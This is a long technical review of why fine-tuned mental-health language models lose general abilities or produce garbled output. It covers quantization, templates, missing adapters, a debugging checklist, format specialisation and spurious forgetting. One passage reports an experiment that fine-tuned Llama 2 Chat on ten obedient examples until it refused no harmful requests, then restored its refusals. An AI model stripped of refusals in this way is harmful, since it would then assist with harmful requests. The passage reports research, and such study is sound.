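Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory, can damage a model's output. With four bits, each weight can take only 16 values, and a group of neighbouring weights usually shares the same set. If one weight in the group is 1.5 and the rest are near 0.01, evenly spaced values from −1.5 to 1.5 lie 0.2 apart, so all the small weights round to the same value. Good methods work around such outliers, but poor ones can cause anything from a few extra mistakes to complete nonsense.

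An overlong prompt can also make the output unintelligible, because the first LLaMA handles up to 2,048 tokens and tends to break down beyond that. A week of sensor readings can exceed this limit, but Ji and colleagues compressed theirs to about 512 tokens, compared with 2,048 or more in earlier formats, so prompt length probably wasn't the cause here.

Other faults leave the text readable, which makes them easier to mistake for a mild loss of instruction following.

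Alpaca's prompt format puts plain headings above the instruction and the response, while Llama 2 Chat's uses bracketed markers. Prompting a model with the wrong chat template could make it continue its prompt, as MentaLLaMA did, but doesn't easily explain word fragments.

The model may answer properly and produce its usual end-of-text token, but the software is set to stop at a different one. Generation then continues, and repetition or an invented user reply obscures the good answer.

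**Adapter not attached.** Developers who use LoRA often publish only the adapter, the small matrices added to the original model. Smukherjee does this for a mental-health dialogue model in *MindBridge-Llama*, so users have to download the original model separately. If they load it without the adapter, they are testing a model that lacks the new training. If the original is a base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, its echoing and rambling can look like forgetting.

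### An order for the checks

Perplexity separates most of the faults that scramble text from those that don't. It measures how well a model predicts a passage that somebody else wrote:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(y_t | y_<t))

where n is the number of tokens in the passage. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10. One that spread its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000. Ji and colleagues used the measure themselves to choose a format for their sensor data, and reported values from 4.31 to 17.22.

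*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) computed the sum inside this formula, the log-likelihood, for about a thousand models on 10,000 short texts. Versions of Llama 2 7B Chat whose names suggest that 10% and 30% of their weights were removed averaged −661 and −677 per text. If a text of that length has about 250 tokens, a network that gave 32,000 possible tokens equal probability would score about −2,600. A substantially damaged model can therefore score very differently from one with no usable weights. The calculation failed to give valid values for 89 of the 1,100 models tried, so unusable output is not especially rare among popular downloads, whatever the cause.

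A sensible order starts with checks that cost nothing and leaves the blame on training until last:

1. Read the repository's file list, upload titles and model card. Look for words such as "diff", "delta" or "adapter", and make sure that the sample code loads the repository it describes.
2. Load the weights and read every warning about missing or unexpected entries. Check that the final normalisation scales are not close to zero. If they are, recover the full weights before going further.
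3. Convert a paragraph to token numbers and back. It should come back unchanged, and the numbers should match those from the original model's tokenizer. The second comparison is essential, since a wrong tokenizer can also convert its own numbers back correctly.
4. Measure perplexity on a page of ordinary English, for both the tuned model and its original. A moderate rise is compatible with training. A value in the thousands usually means that the weights, tokenizer or arithmetic are faulty.
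5. Repeat the measurement without quantization and in 32-bit arithmetic. If perplexity drops sharply, switch the two settings back one at a time to find the culprit.
6. If the model uses an adapter, run the same prompt with it attached and detached, always taking the highest-scoring token. Identical token probabilities mean that the adapter isn't having any effect.
7. Print the exact text that goes into the model, markers included, and compare it with a training example. Count its tokens and check that they fit within the model's limit.
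8. Look at where the answer should have ended. If the closing token is there and the software ran past it, correct the stop setting. If the model never produces the token, check whether the training examples contained it.
9. Reproduce one of the developers' published results on the original task. After that, give the new prompt to the tuned model and to the model it came from, each in its own template and with the same sampling settings. If only the tuned model fails, repeatedly, training is the likely cause.

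## What happened to general abilities in other mental-health models

Developers who compare a tuned mental-health model with its original usually do so on mental-health tasks, where the tuned model tends to do better. For example, *MentalChat16K* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tuned seven models on counselling exchanges and compared each with its original on counselling questions. Comparisons on other tasks are too rare to show how common a loss of general abilities is. *MentalArena* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2024) tested directly for forgetting in a model trained on conversations with itself. *PHR-chat* (Agarwal and Arora, 2023), a student project, describes two therapy chatbots whose general abilities a public leaderboard later measured.

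| | MentalArena | Therapy chatbots | MentalChat16K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Llama-3-8b and GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama 2 Chat, 7B and 13B | Five 7B models and two larger Mixtral models |
| Data | About 18,000 generated examples | 1,000 therapy examples, a fifth of them apparently held back | 9,775 synthetic exchanges and 6,338 drawn from interviews |
| Method | LoRA, rank 64, for Llama; OpenAI's default fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 | LoRA, rank 64, on 4-bit weights; 2 or 3 epochs | LoRA, rank 64, on 4-bit weights; 5 epochs |
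| Test | 21 general tasks, before and after | Leaderboard benchmarks, after only | 200 counselling questions, before and after |

### MentalArena's forgetting test

In MentalArena, one model plays both a patient and a therapist. Li and colleagues gave the patient one of 106 case descriptions by clinical psychologists, covering history, beliefs and ways of coping, along with a matching pattern of behaviour. The therapist asked questions, then described the patient's problem. If that description wasn't close enough to the original, GPT-4-turbo suggested what to ask next. The therapist then proposed diagnoses, treatments and medication. The conversations and the best proposals became training examples. The training answers were therefore much more varied than the yes-or-no labels used for Mental-LLM.

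The final Llama version went through four rounds, with 4, 5, 7 and 7 epochs of training. Its average on six medical and mental-health tests rose from 54.75 to 61.39, then fell in a fifth and a sixth round, so the team kept the model from the fourth.

To check for forgetting, Li and colleagues tested the models on 100 questions from each of 21 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language and reasoning problems. Llama's average score rose from 17.93 to 21.08, and GPT-3.5's from 19.44 to 26.49. Llama improved on twelve tasks, stayed level on seven and fell on two. The published results abbreviate the task names, so the names below are partly guesses.

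| Task | Llama-3-8b before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judging what a sentence presupposes | 28 | 25 |
| Applying newly defined arithmetic operators | 96 | 95 |
| Changing a sentence's tense | 83 | 83 |
| Sorting words | 20 | 29 |
| Unscrambling words | 77 | 83 |
| Spotting logical fallacies | −98 | −98 |

With 100 questions per task, falls of one and three points could easily be chance. Some of the average gain could be chance too.

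The negative scores mean that these aren't plain percentages of correct answers. They fit a scale on which 0 is what guessing would earn and 100 is perfect:

score = 100 × (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the share of answers the model got right and c is the share that guessing would get right. On a task with two options, c is 0.5, so a score of −98 means one correct answer in 100, where guessing would get about 50. Llama either chose the wrong option on nearly every question or, which seems much more likely, gave answers in a form that the scoring didn't accept. That would be a failure to follow the required format, but the problem existed before the training, and the score had almost no room to fall further.

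Other tasks are uninformative for a different reason. Both original models and both tuned ones score exactly −14 on one task and 12 on another. This would happen if all four models repeated a single answer regardless of the question. A model that already did this before tuning could lose a good deal of ability without its score changing.

The tasks with open answers are more useful here because the model has to follow a short instruction (sort words, unscramble them or change a sentence's tense) and return only the result. Llama did about as well or better on all of these after training, which is modest evidence that it kept the ability to follow short instructions. None of the 21 tasks resembles the five-part report in the MindGuard test, so they don't test how well it follows longer instructions.

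Li and colleagues suggest that the general scores rose because their data imitate how people think, and people think alike, but they don't test this. A simpler possible explanation is that training on thousands of clear questions and answers may have taught the models to format their answers in a way the scoring method could process.

The GPT-3.5 figures deserve particular caution. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model scored 46.18 after the first round of training, 91.08 after the second and 46.50 after the third. Training wouldn't add and then remove this much medical knowledge, so the second score probably reflects a change in answer format or a scoring error. The team selected the second-round version as the best. The main results give this version 97.56 on a test of the causes of distress, but the round-by-round results give 32.80, and only the lower figure fits the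 published average.

### Older detection models on medical exams

Li and colleagues also ran MentaLLaMA and both Mental-LLM models on their tests. The first three columns below are medical question sets, and the last is stress detection in Reddit posts. All scores are percentages correct.

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentaLLaMA 13B | 28.32 | 12.42 | 28.96 | 62.08 |
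| Mental-Alpaca | 28.32 | 12.42 | 0.00 | 64.98 |
| Mental-FLAN-T5 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 49.09 | 63.29 |
| Llama-3-8b, untuned | 70.52 | 42.04 | 86.59 | 58.45 |
| Llama-3-8b, MentalArena | 78.03 | 50.32 | 92.68 | 65.46 |

The three older models beat untuned Llama 3 at detecting stress but score very poorly on the exams. A lack of medical knowledge can't fully explain those scores. MedQA questions have four options, so a model picking at random would get about a quarter right, and its chance of missing 100 out of 100 would be about three in ten trillion. Mental-FLAN-T5's score of zero therefore means that it almost never gave an answer in a form the scoring accepted. A model trained to reply with mental-health labels might well answer "no" to a question that asks for a letter.

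MentaLLaMA and Mental-Alpaca have identical scores, to two decimal places, on two of the exams. These matches are unlikely to reflect equal medical knowledge. Both models may have given the same fixed answer to every question, or the scoring may have treated their unusable answers in the same way.

Among the published exam results for these models, the scores of zero come closest to showing a failure to follow instructions. But they don't show that the models lost this ability, because Li and colleagues didn't test Alpaca, FLAN-T5 or Llama 2, from which the older models were fine-tuned. Llama 3 is not a suitable substitute because it is a newer and stronger family. FLAN-T5 might have answered with letters before the mental-health training, which would make that training the likely cause of the failure.

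The scoring may also be wrong. GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored 25.52 on a depression-detection test where Llama 3 scored 74.81. If the test has yes-or-no answers, as depression detection usually does, GPT-4o's score is about half what random guessing would get. Presumably GPT-4o could detect depression, and its low score came from errors in parsing its replies or from reversed labels.

The exam scores for MentaLLaMA also seem to conflict with Ji and colleagues' finding that it kept acceptable performance on MMLU. Testers often score MMLU by checking which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability, without having it write an answer. If Ji and colleagues did that and Li and colleagues read written answers, both results could be right. MentaLLaMA would then have kept much of its knowledge but no longer reliably answered exam questions in the requested form.

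Mental-Alpaca's stress score also implies that Li and colleagues ran a working model. A network running on weight differences alone, as Ji and colleagues' copy may have done, could hardly label posts better than chance. Li and colleagues may have added the original weights back first, or they may have followed the model card's sample code and tested the general assistant that it loads. Their published results don't show which they did.

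### The Llama 2 therapy chatbots

Agarwal and Arora built their chatbots for a health-records app, to offer basic support and encourage people to seek professional help. The models are on Hugging Face under the account vibhorag101, with a standing instruction to act as a "helpful and joyous mental therapy assistant" and answer as cheerfully as possible. The training was light. If 800 of the 1,000 examples were used for training, in batches of two, the larger model would have had 800 updates over two epochs and the smaller 1,200 over three.

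The cards for the two models list these leaderboard scores:

| Benchmark | 13B therapy model | 7B therapy model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 23.12 | 39.77 | 25 |
| ARC (school science) | 38.82 | 52.39 | about 25 |
| HellaSwag | 72.76 | 75.39 | 25 |
| Winogrande | 65.59 | 71.19 | 50 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.92 | 42.89 | varies |
| GSM8K | 7.81 | 5.91 | about 0 |

The larger model does no better than chance on MMLU, but on HellaSwag it still picks the right ending for an everyday description 73% of the time. It clearly isn't producing scrambled text, because then its HellaSwag score would be near 25%, like that of the broken merged model on the same leaderboard.

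Neither card lists scores for the untuned chat model, so the drop on MMLU has to be estimated from other sources. A copy of Meta's model card hosted by Mintlify lists MMLU scores of 54.8 for the Llama 2 13B base model and 45.3 for the 7B one. The listing *llama2 13b chat v1* also gives 54.8 for the chat version, along with 80.7 on HellaSwag, but the exact MMLU match suggests that somebody copied the base model's figures. Meta's chat training alone is unlikely to have removed 30 points, so the 13B therapy model's MMLU score probably did fall sharply between Meta's release of the chat model and the leaderboard evaluation.

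The 7B model's apparent loss of 5 or 6 points is much less certain. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reported that the same model can get widely different MMLU scores depending on the software used to run the test, enough to change how models rank. The whole drop could come from comparing a score produced by Meta's software with one produced by the leaderboard's.

The therapy training recipe alone doesn't explain the 13B model's low MMLU score. The 7B model was trained on the same kind of data, with the same LoRA settings and for one more epoch, yet its MMLU score stayed well above chance. This gap doesn't show in the overall averages on the model cards, 42.5 and 42.84, because the 7B model's average includes a seventh benchmark, on which it scored only 12.3. On the six benchmarks they share, the 7B model averages 47.9. The larger model may have been more fragile,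 or its particular run may have gone wrong.

Random guessing on MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions would almost never score as low as 23.12. A model that chose the same letter every time could, because the four letters aren't correct equally often. This might happen if training had broken the link between an answer and its letter, or if the arithmetic had failed and the software defaulted to the first option when it got invalid values. Either fault could leave the HellaSwag score partly intact, since HellaSwag's scoring compares the probabilities of whole endings and its prompts have a different format. But ARC also uses whole answers, and the larger model is weak there too, so a problem confined to letters is a less convincing explanation.

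Researchers can find out by running the original chat model and the therapy model through the same software and recording which letter each picks on every question. If the therapy model always picks A, the next step is to repeat the run in 32-bit arithmetic.

On the smaller model's card, vibhorag101 tells users to load the tokenizer with an option that adds an end-of-text token. This is useful in training, but when someone runs the model, the option can put that token after the prompt, where the answer should begin. Users who follow the card could therefore get poor replies caused by this setting rather than by the model's weights.

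Most of these scores don't measure instruction following. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1* describes tests that begin with worked examples, 5 for MMLU and 25 for ARC, so even a base model can copy the pattern. The software then compares the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answer options. GSM8K is the exception because the model has to write out a solution, but both chatbots score so low on it that the results are hard to interpret without the original model's score.

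### MentalChat16K and the limits of counselling scores

MentalChat16K combines two kinds of counselling exchange. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the synthetic ones, which cover 33 topics. The others came from 378 transcripts of sessions between health coaches and people caring for hospice or palliative patients. To protect privacy, MentalChat16K used a locally run Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 to condense each transcript page into a single question and reply.

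Each original model and its tuned versions then answered 200 questions from Reddit and a mental-health forum. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro rated every reply from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including empathy, safety and clarity. Four people also ranked seven models' replies to 50 of the questions, with 1 as the best. The table shows the average of the seven ratings, with GPT-4 Turbo's first and Gemini Pro's second.

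| Starting model | Untuned | Tuned on interviews | Tuned on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (base) | 2.45 / 5.59 | 7.32 / 8.00 | 7.83 / 7.91 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 (base) | 5.68 / 6.95 | 7.38 / 8.18 | 7.86 / 7.97 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 7.94 / 8.04 | 7.42 / 8.11 | 8.10 / 7.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (base) | 6.50 / 6.99 | 7.50 / 8.04 | 8.09 / 7.98 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 5.84 / 5.25 | 7.57 / 8.01 | 8.07 / 8.00 |

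Llama 2 7B gains by far the most in GPT-4's ratings, as expected of a base model. It had never learned to answer requests, and fine-tuning on thousands of counselling questions and replies taught it to follow at least one kind of instruction. Its improvement therefore can't show whether the same data would damage a chat model.

Mistral 7B Instruct is the better test because it could already answer before this training. Its GPT-4 ratings fell on all seven qualities after training on the interview data, and five of the falls were statistically significant. The largest falls were in safety, from 7.84 to 7.05, and in keeping to appropriate boundaries, from 7.48 to 6.73. Keeping to boundaries includes being clear about the limits of the advice and steering people in complex situations towards professional help, which general chat models often learn to do. GPT-4's ratings for boundaries also fell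 for two other chat models, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and Zephyr.

The interview result is weak evidence that tuning damaged an earlier habit. Gemini rated the tuned Mistral slightly higher on all seven qualities, and the human judges also preferred it, improving its average rank from 3.20 to 2.55. MentalChat16K suggests that GPT-4 may favour GPT-3.5's writing because the style is close to its own, and GPT-4 also preferred the models tuned on synthetic data almost everywhere. The interview result would also show a change in the quality of counselling rather than a failure to follow instructions.

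Both automated judges rated untuned Mixtral 8x7B Instruct below the Mixtral base model, and the human judges gave it an average rank of 6.25 out of 7. A model trained to answer requests shouldn't be worse at answering them than its own base model, so the wrong chat template or another fault in running it could have produced this result. Such a fault can look like forgetting if it affects a tuned model, or make fine-tuning look more helpful than it was if it affects the untuned model.

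Xu and colleagues gave every model the same standing instruction, to be helpful and empathetic and to answer comprehensively. The training replies are long, averaging about 236 words in one part of the data and 364 in the other, so a tuned model can do well in this evaluation by writing another long, kind reply. Asking the same models to answer some of the 200 questions in exactly three sentences would have been an easy way to test whether they could still follow a different instruction.

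## How narrow training data weakens instruction following

After training on labels, Mental-Alpaca stopped giving reasons, even when prompted for them. This is largely due to how the loss works when every training answer is a label.

Suppose a developer trains a chat model on posts that end with the question "Does the poster suffer from depression? Answer yes or no." *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) describes a typical recipe for this, in which the model is prompted to output only a label and only the label's tokens count towards the loss.

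If the model initially opens its answer with "Yes" 20% of the time, "No" 20% of the time, and something like "Based on the post" otherwise, the loss on each example is 1.61. If training moves all the probability onto the two labels, half on each, the loss falls to 0.69, although the model still isn't using anything in the post. To reach 0.11, it has to give the right label a probability of 0.9, which requires telling one post from another. So about 60% of the improvement comes from learning to answer with a label at all.

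The easy part also tends to come first. A model gives each token k a score s_k before converting the scores to probabilities, and the loss changes with that score at the rate

∂L/∂s_k = p_k − 1 if k is the correct token, and p_k if it isn't

"Based" is never the correct token, so every training example pushes its score down. Half the examples push the score for "Yes" up and half push it down, but at the start the upward pushes are much larger (0.8 against 0.2). The average push on "Yes" reaches zero only when its probability is 0.5. After that, the model can improve only by learning differences between posts.

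Every training prompt asks for a label, so the rule "always give a label" fits the training data as well as "give a label when the prompt asks for one." Fine-tuning therefore doesn't require the model to learn to use the instruction.

Now a user gives the model a similar post and asks for a three-point summary. The post, the chat template and the cue to reply all look like the training data, and only the request is different. Suppose the original model would have started with "1" and considered it 600 times as likely as "Yes", a lead of 6.4 in the scores. If training raised "Yes" by 8 relative to other openings, and 90% of that increase carries over to the new prompt, "Yes" is now about twice as likely as "1". Every training answer stopped after the label, so this one probably does too, and the user gets "Yes" instead of a summary. (The numbers are invented, but they show how a model can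 fail completely on a request it never saw in training.)

### The form of the answer comes first

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) called this problem format specialisation in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. They used "format" to mean whatever the training answers have in common, such as their length, language, style and punctuation. They trained mT5 XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion weights, to answer only "True" or "False" depending on whether one sentence follows from another.

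The model was also tested during training on quiz questions, with one worked example in each prompt. After 300 training steps, 90% of its quiz answers were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its answers to requests for a German translation were also "True" or "False". When asked to summarize a news story about Lewis Hamilton winning the Italian Grand Prix, the fine-tuned model wrote "True", while the original model mistakenly wrote that he had won the British Grand Prix.

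Wang and colleagues tested whether the model learned the format before the task by shuffling the labels in a copy of the training data. The shuffled data can teach a model to write "True" or "False" but not when each is correct. They compared the weight changes that the real and shuffled data would produce, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was close to 1 at the start of training and about 0.2 after 400 steps. So early in training, the model learned almost the same thing from the real labels as it would have from random ones.

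They also tried to keep the format out of the model's weights. They froze the model and trained a short sequence of artificial input vectors to learn the format, then trained the model with those vectors added to its input. They removed the vectors for tasks in other formats.

| Test, with one worked example | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Format kept separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions (TriviaQA) | 17.58 | 0.15 | 17.64 |
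| Quiz questions (web_questions) | 9.70 | 0.05 | 11.07 |
| English to German | 3.97 | 0.00 | 2.02 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 6.41 | 0.00 | 7.02 |
| Another sentence-inference task (CB) | 46.43 | 73.21 | 66.07 |

The tests use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a row. Keeping the format separate preserved the quiz and summary scores, while the model still learned the inference task (92.78% correct, against 92.06% with ordinary fine-tuning). Training the string and the model together didn't help; the TriviaQA score was only 0.75. This is good evidence that the format caused most of the damage, rather than the subject matter or further training itself.

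Training on longer answers can cause the same problem. After Wang and colleagues trained the model to translate English into French, its score on German translation with four worked examples fell from 8.83 to 0.18, as would happen if it kept writing French. Its TriviaQA score fell from 19.02 to 3.15.

However, mT5 is an awkward stand-in for a chat model because it had no training in following instructions and did poorly on most of these tests to begin with. It lost the ability to pick up a task from an example in the prompt, which is related to instruction following but not the same.

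In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on 2,000 examples of one task at a time. The same base model was used for one version of MentaLLaMA, a mental-health model. Versions trained to classify reviews, paraphrases or sentence pairs mostly printed labels when asked to write summaries or questions, and scored almost zero on those tasks.

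The first prompts all began with the same "###" marker. When given a second set without it, the model trained on Amazon reviews began to produce usable summaries, though it still failed at writing questions. The model had therefore kept some ability to summarise, and the old prompt's resemblance to the training data had been part of the problem.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues also report that training on summaries or questions generally did not harm classification. This result is less informative than it sounds because they scored classification by comparing only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so a model that would have written a paragraph instead of a label could still get full marks. Their learning rate of 0.002 was 100 times Mental-Alpaca's and may have exaggerated the damage.

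Label training doesn't always have this effect. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 0.854 on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions such as word limits, before fine-tuning on 42,000 one-token labels and 0.856 afterward. This may be because a recent chat model already answers with a bare label when a prompt asks for one. The labels would then already have most of the probability, so training would do little to make other openings less likely. Alpaca was a much weaker instruction follower, so it probably had more of the format left to learn.

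### Hidden or erased

A model that answers "Yes" to a request for a summary may still be able to summarise. If the ability is still in the weights, retraining should restore it much faster than a model could learn it from scratch.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies to test how further training affects what a model has already learned. They trained a new model on facts about 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on facts about 20,000 more people. Within 150 steps of that last stage, its accuracy on the original questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10%.

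Zheng and colleagues then retrained the damaged model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for models from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the model from the end of the second round. Questions about one person's birthday can't teach a model another person's birthday, so the model must have kept the facts in the test half. It had stopped using them to answer questions, which the researchers call spurious forgetting.

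The retraining used half of the old task's data. Their other experiment needed far less and used a real chat model, Llama 2 7B Chat, which initially refused every harmful request in a test set. After ten epochs on ten examples that taught it to be completely obedient, it refused none. They then trained it for ten epochs on ten refusals written by the original model, and it refused about 99% again. Refusing is a way of responding to a request rather than a fact, so this experiment is closer to instruction following. But refusals are all very similar, and ten examples might not be enough to restore a chat model's ability to keep to word limits, use section headings and do everything else it could do before.

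Researchers disagree about where in the network this happens. Zheng and colleagues found that the early damage mainly involved the lowest layers, which process the input first, and that freezing those layers reduced it. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that the habit of doing a task affects only the first few tokens of an answer, so retraining the output layers alone can restore it. Both could be right, because retraining the output layers might compensate for changes in the lower ones. If the habit affects only the first few tokens, writing "The reasons are: 1." as the start of Mental-Alpaca's answer should be enough to get an explanation.

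Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a more detailed mechanism. For each prompt, a network computes a hidden state, the list of numbers from which its last layer calculates the scores for the next token. In a simplified network, training on new facts moves the hidden state h of an old fact at approximately the rate

dh/dt = −α · δ̄

Here α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the prompts have in common. δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts, meaning the direction in which a change to the hidden state would increase the loss. Errors from answers spread across the vocabulary point in different directions and mostly cancel, but if the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, the errors point in similar directions and every old hidden state moves the same way. The new answers then outrank the correct answers for the old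 facts, although the differences between the old facts remain. Even at the worst point, the simplified network ranked the correct answer for most old facts first among the answers in the same half of the vocabulary.

Palit and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 1B, a small base model, using facts it could already recall. They trained it on new facts whose answers began with different tokens from the old ones. Recall of the old facts fell sharply while the model had still learned almost none of the new ones. Removing the strongest pattern from each matrix's weight change restored most of the old facts, but removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference.

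When the new facts were random details about invented people, recall of the old facts recovered without any repair as training continued, then slowly declined. It never recovered when the new facts were the makers of real products. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's type gives a clue to its maker, so the common shift stays useful and training doesn't undo it. A post's wording also gives a clue to its label, so by the same reasoning, label training would leave the shift in place however long it continued.

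Labels look like an extreme case of answers from one part of the vocabulary, since there may be only two of them. But this experiment was about facts, and nobody has shown that the same shift hides the ability to follow instructions. The experiment also found a slower loss that removing the shared pattern didn't repair. Whether an ability is hidden or erased may therefore depend partly on time, with the model losing access to the ability first and gradually losing the ability itself later.

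### Answers the original model finds improbable

Two datasets with the same format can do very different amounts of damage, possibly because their answers differ in how far they are from what the model would have written. By the formula above, training pushes the correct token's score up by 0.1 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, but by 0.99 if the probability was 0.01. Unexpected wording therefore tends to cause larger changes to the weights, and other abilities use the same weights.

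*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of training answers to the same 374 Python problems: the dataset's own solutions, correct solutions written by the model being trained, and the dataset's solutions without the tokens that the model gave a probability below 0.4. This filter left out about a fifth to a quarter of the tokens. All three runs used LoRA.

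| Llama 3 8B Instruct | School maths (GSM8K) | Size of weight change |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.6% | 0 |
| Trained on the dataset's solutions | 18.5% | 17.75 |
| Trained on its own solutions | 78.4% | 6.53 |
| Dataset's solutions, improbable tokens left out | 75.4% | 0.55 |

Training on a few hundred short programs severely lowered the model's arithmetic scores, but training on the same problems did no harm when the solutions were in the model's own words. Wu and colleagues didn't count how many of the wrong maths answers were format failures, so some of the drop could be format specialisation.

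The size of the weight change can't fully explain the loss of performance on other tasks. Training Gemma 2 2B on the dataset's solutions changed its weights by 5.69 and lowered its average performance on other tasks by 38%. Training it on its own rewording of those solutions changed the weights by nearly the same amount, 5.78, but lowered performance by 3%. Other methods held Llama's weight change to between 0.5 and 0.8, yet its performance on other tasks still fell by 4 to 11%. The loss seems to depend on which weights change, or in which direction, as well as by how much.

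Another of their results complicates the explanation, because much of the benefit apparently came from leaving out a quarter of the tokens, whichever they were. Leaving out a random quarter cut Gemma's loss on other tasks from 38% to 9%, and leaving out the most probable quarter cut it to 8%. Removing the improbable tokens still worked best, with no loss.

Instruction following held up much better than arithmetic. Llama's IFEval score fell from 73.7 to 68.8 after training on the dataset's full solutions, but was 73.8 after training that left out the improbable tokens. Gemma's score rose from 57.6 to 60.2 after training on the full solutions. These results support the explanation for Llama but count against it for Gemma.

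A model may give the correct token a low probability because it spreads probability across many tokens or because it puts nearly all of it on a different one. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.01. In the first case, 99 other tokens might also have 0.01 each, while in the second, one other token might have 0.97. Training pushes the correct token up by 0.99 in both cases. It pushes each of the other tokens down by only 0.01 in the first case, but pushes the dominant token down by 0.97 in the second.

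Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call the second case a confident conflict. They detect it with entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability widely and close to zero when one token has nearly all of it. In a trial run, ignoring the loss on tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy nearly eliminated the decline in general abilities. They then developed a gentler version that multiplies each token's loss by its entropy, scaled to between 0 and 1.

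Their medical experiment is the closest of these tests to clinical text. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on medical reasoning problems with ordinary SFT and with the entropy weighting:

| | Medical exams (average) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.6 | 85.0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| Entropy-weighted SFT | 73.7 | 81.7 |

Ordinary training raised exam scores by one point but lowered instruction-following scores by almost ten, so long, fluent training answers don't guarantee that a chat model keeps this ability. The weighting prevented about two-thirds of the loss, so confident conflicts may explain much of it. But the weighting also reduces training on every other token the model was sure of, which could account for some of the protection. Diao and colleagues found that ordinary SFT on mathematics data lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's IFEval score by only 1.5 points.

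### Predictions for mental-health data

These explanations are compatible, and all of them could apply to the same model. They do suggest different problems for different kinds of data.

| Training data | Expected failure from format specialisation | How improbable the answers are |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | "Yes" or "1" in reply to any request | Low if the model already gives labels when asked, high where a label contradicts its confident guess |
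| Labels with explanations | "Yes. Reasoning: The poster…" | Probably low when a chat model wrote the explanations |
| Counselling dialogues | A long, sympathetic reply, whatever length the prompt sets | Low for replies from a chat model, higher for human counsellors' own words |
| Raw articles | More text in the style of the prompt instead of an answer | Often high, since people wrote all of it |

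If the ability to follow instructions is mostly hidden, training on a modest number of varied instructions and answers should restore it in all four cases. Long training on raw articles would probably do the most permanent damage, because the model also has to store many new facts.

The prediction for training on labels alone has the best support. Wang and colleagues and Yang, Zhang and colleagues both observed the predicted effect outside mental health, and it matches Mental-Alpaca's failure to give reasons. The Mental-LLM models' zero scores on some medical exams also fit, though nobody has published the models' answers.

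The only direct evidence on training with labels and explanations suggests that adding explanations doesn't preserve instruction following. MentaLLaMA's one printed output in the MindGuard test continued the instructions instead of starting with "Yes. Reasoning:".

MentalChat16K comes close to testing whether improbable answers in counselling data do more harm, although its developers didn't design it for that. The interview data should have been fairly familiar to Mistral 7B Instruct, which had written the condensed versions, while the synthetic replies came from GPT-3.5. If unfamiliar wording were the main danger, the synthetic data should have harmed Mistral more, but GPT-4's average rating of the model fell after training on the interviews and rose after training on the synthetic replies. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the other judges disagreed with GPT-4 and the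 interview replies could contain details from the transcripts that no model would have guessed from the question alone.

The prediction about raw articles remains untested on mental-health text, because MindGuard's training also included general web text and SFT.

No one has tested whether brief retraining restores a mental-health model's ability to explain its labels. Someone could train a working copy of Mental-Alpaca on a few dozen general requests, none of them asking for reasons, and then ask it again for explanations. A quick recovery would suggest that the ability was hidden rather than lost. It would be just as easy to measure the probability Alpaca assigned to each of the original training labels, which would show whether those labels often conflicted with its confident predictions.

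### Why random word pieces need another explanation

Under all of these explanations, the model would still produce text in some language. Format specialisation would produce a label or a stock phrase. If the training examples lacked an end-of-answer token, the model might repeat the label until it reached the length limit. A shift towards the training answers would have the same result, because it favours the tokens in those answers. Training on improbably worded answers may damage other abilities, but those answers are still readable sentences or programs.

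Ordinary SFT works against the kind of output that Ji and colleagues attributed to Mental-LLM. "Mayo" and "paramsReset" are never the correct token in a set of yes-or-no answers, so by the formula above, every training example lowers their scores very slightly. They would fill an answer only if the model had broken down much more broadly.

Training a language model only as a classifier can cause such a breakdown. The developer attaches a new output layer that turns the hidden state into a single probability, such as the chance that a patient will die within 30 days. The loss depends only on that probability, so the original output layer, which turns hidden states into words, does not affect it. Training can therefore change the hidden states in ways that improve classification, even if the original layer can no longer turn them into sensible text.

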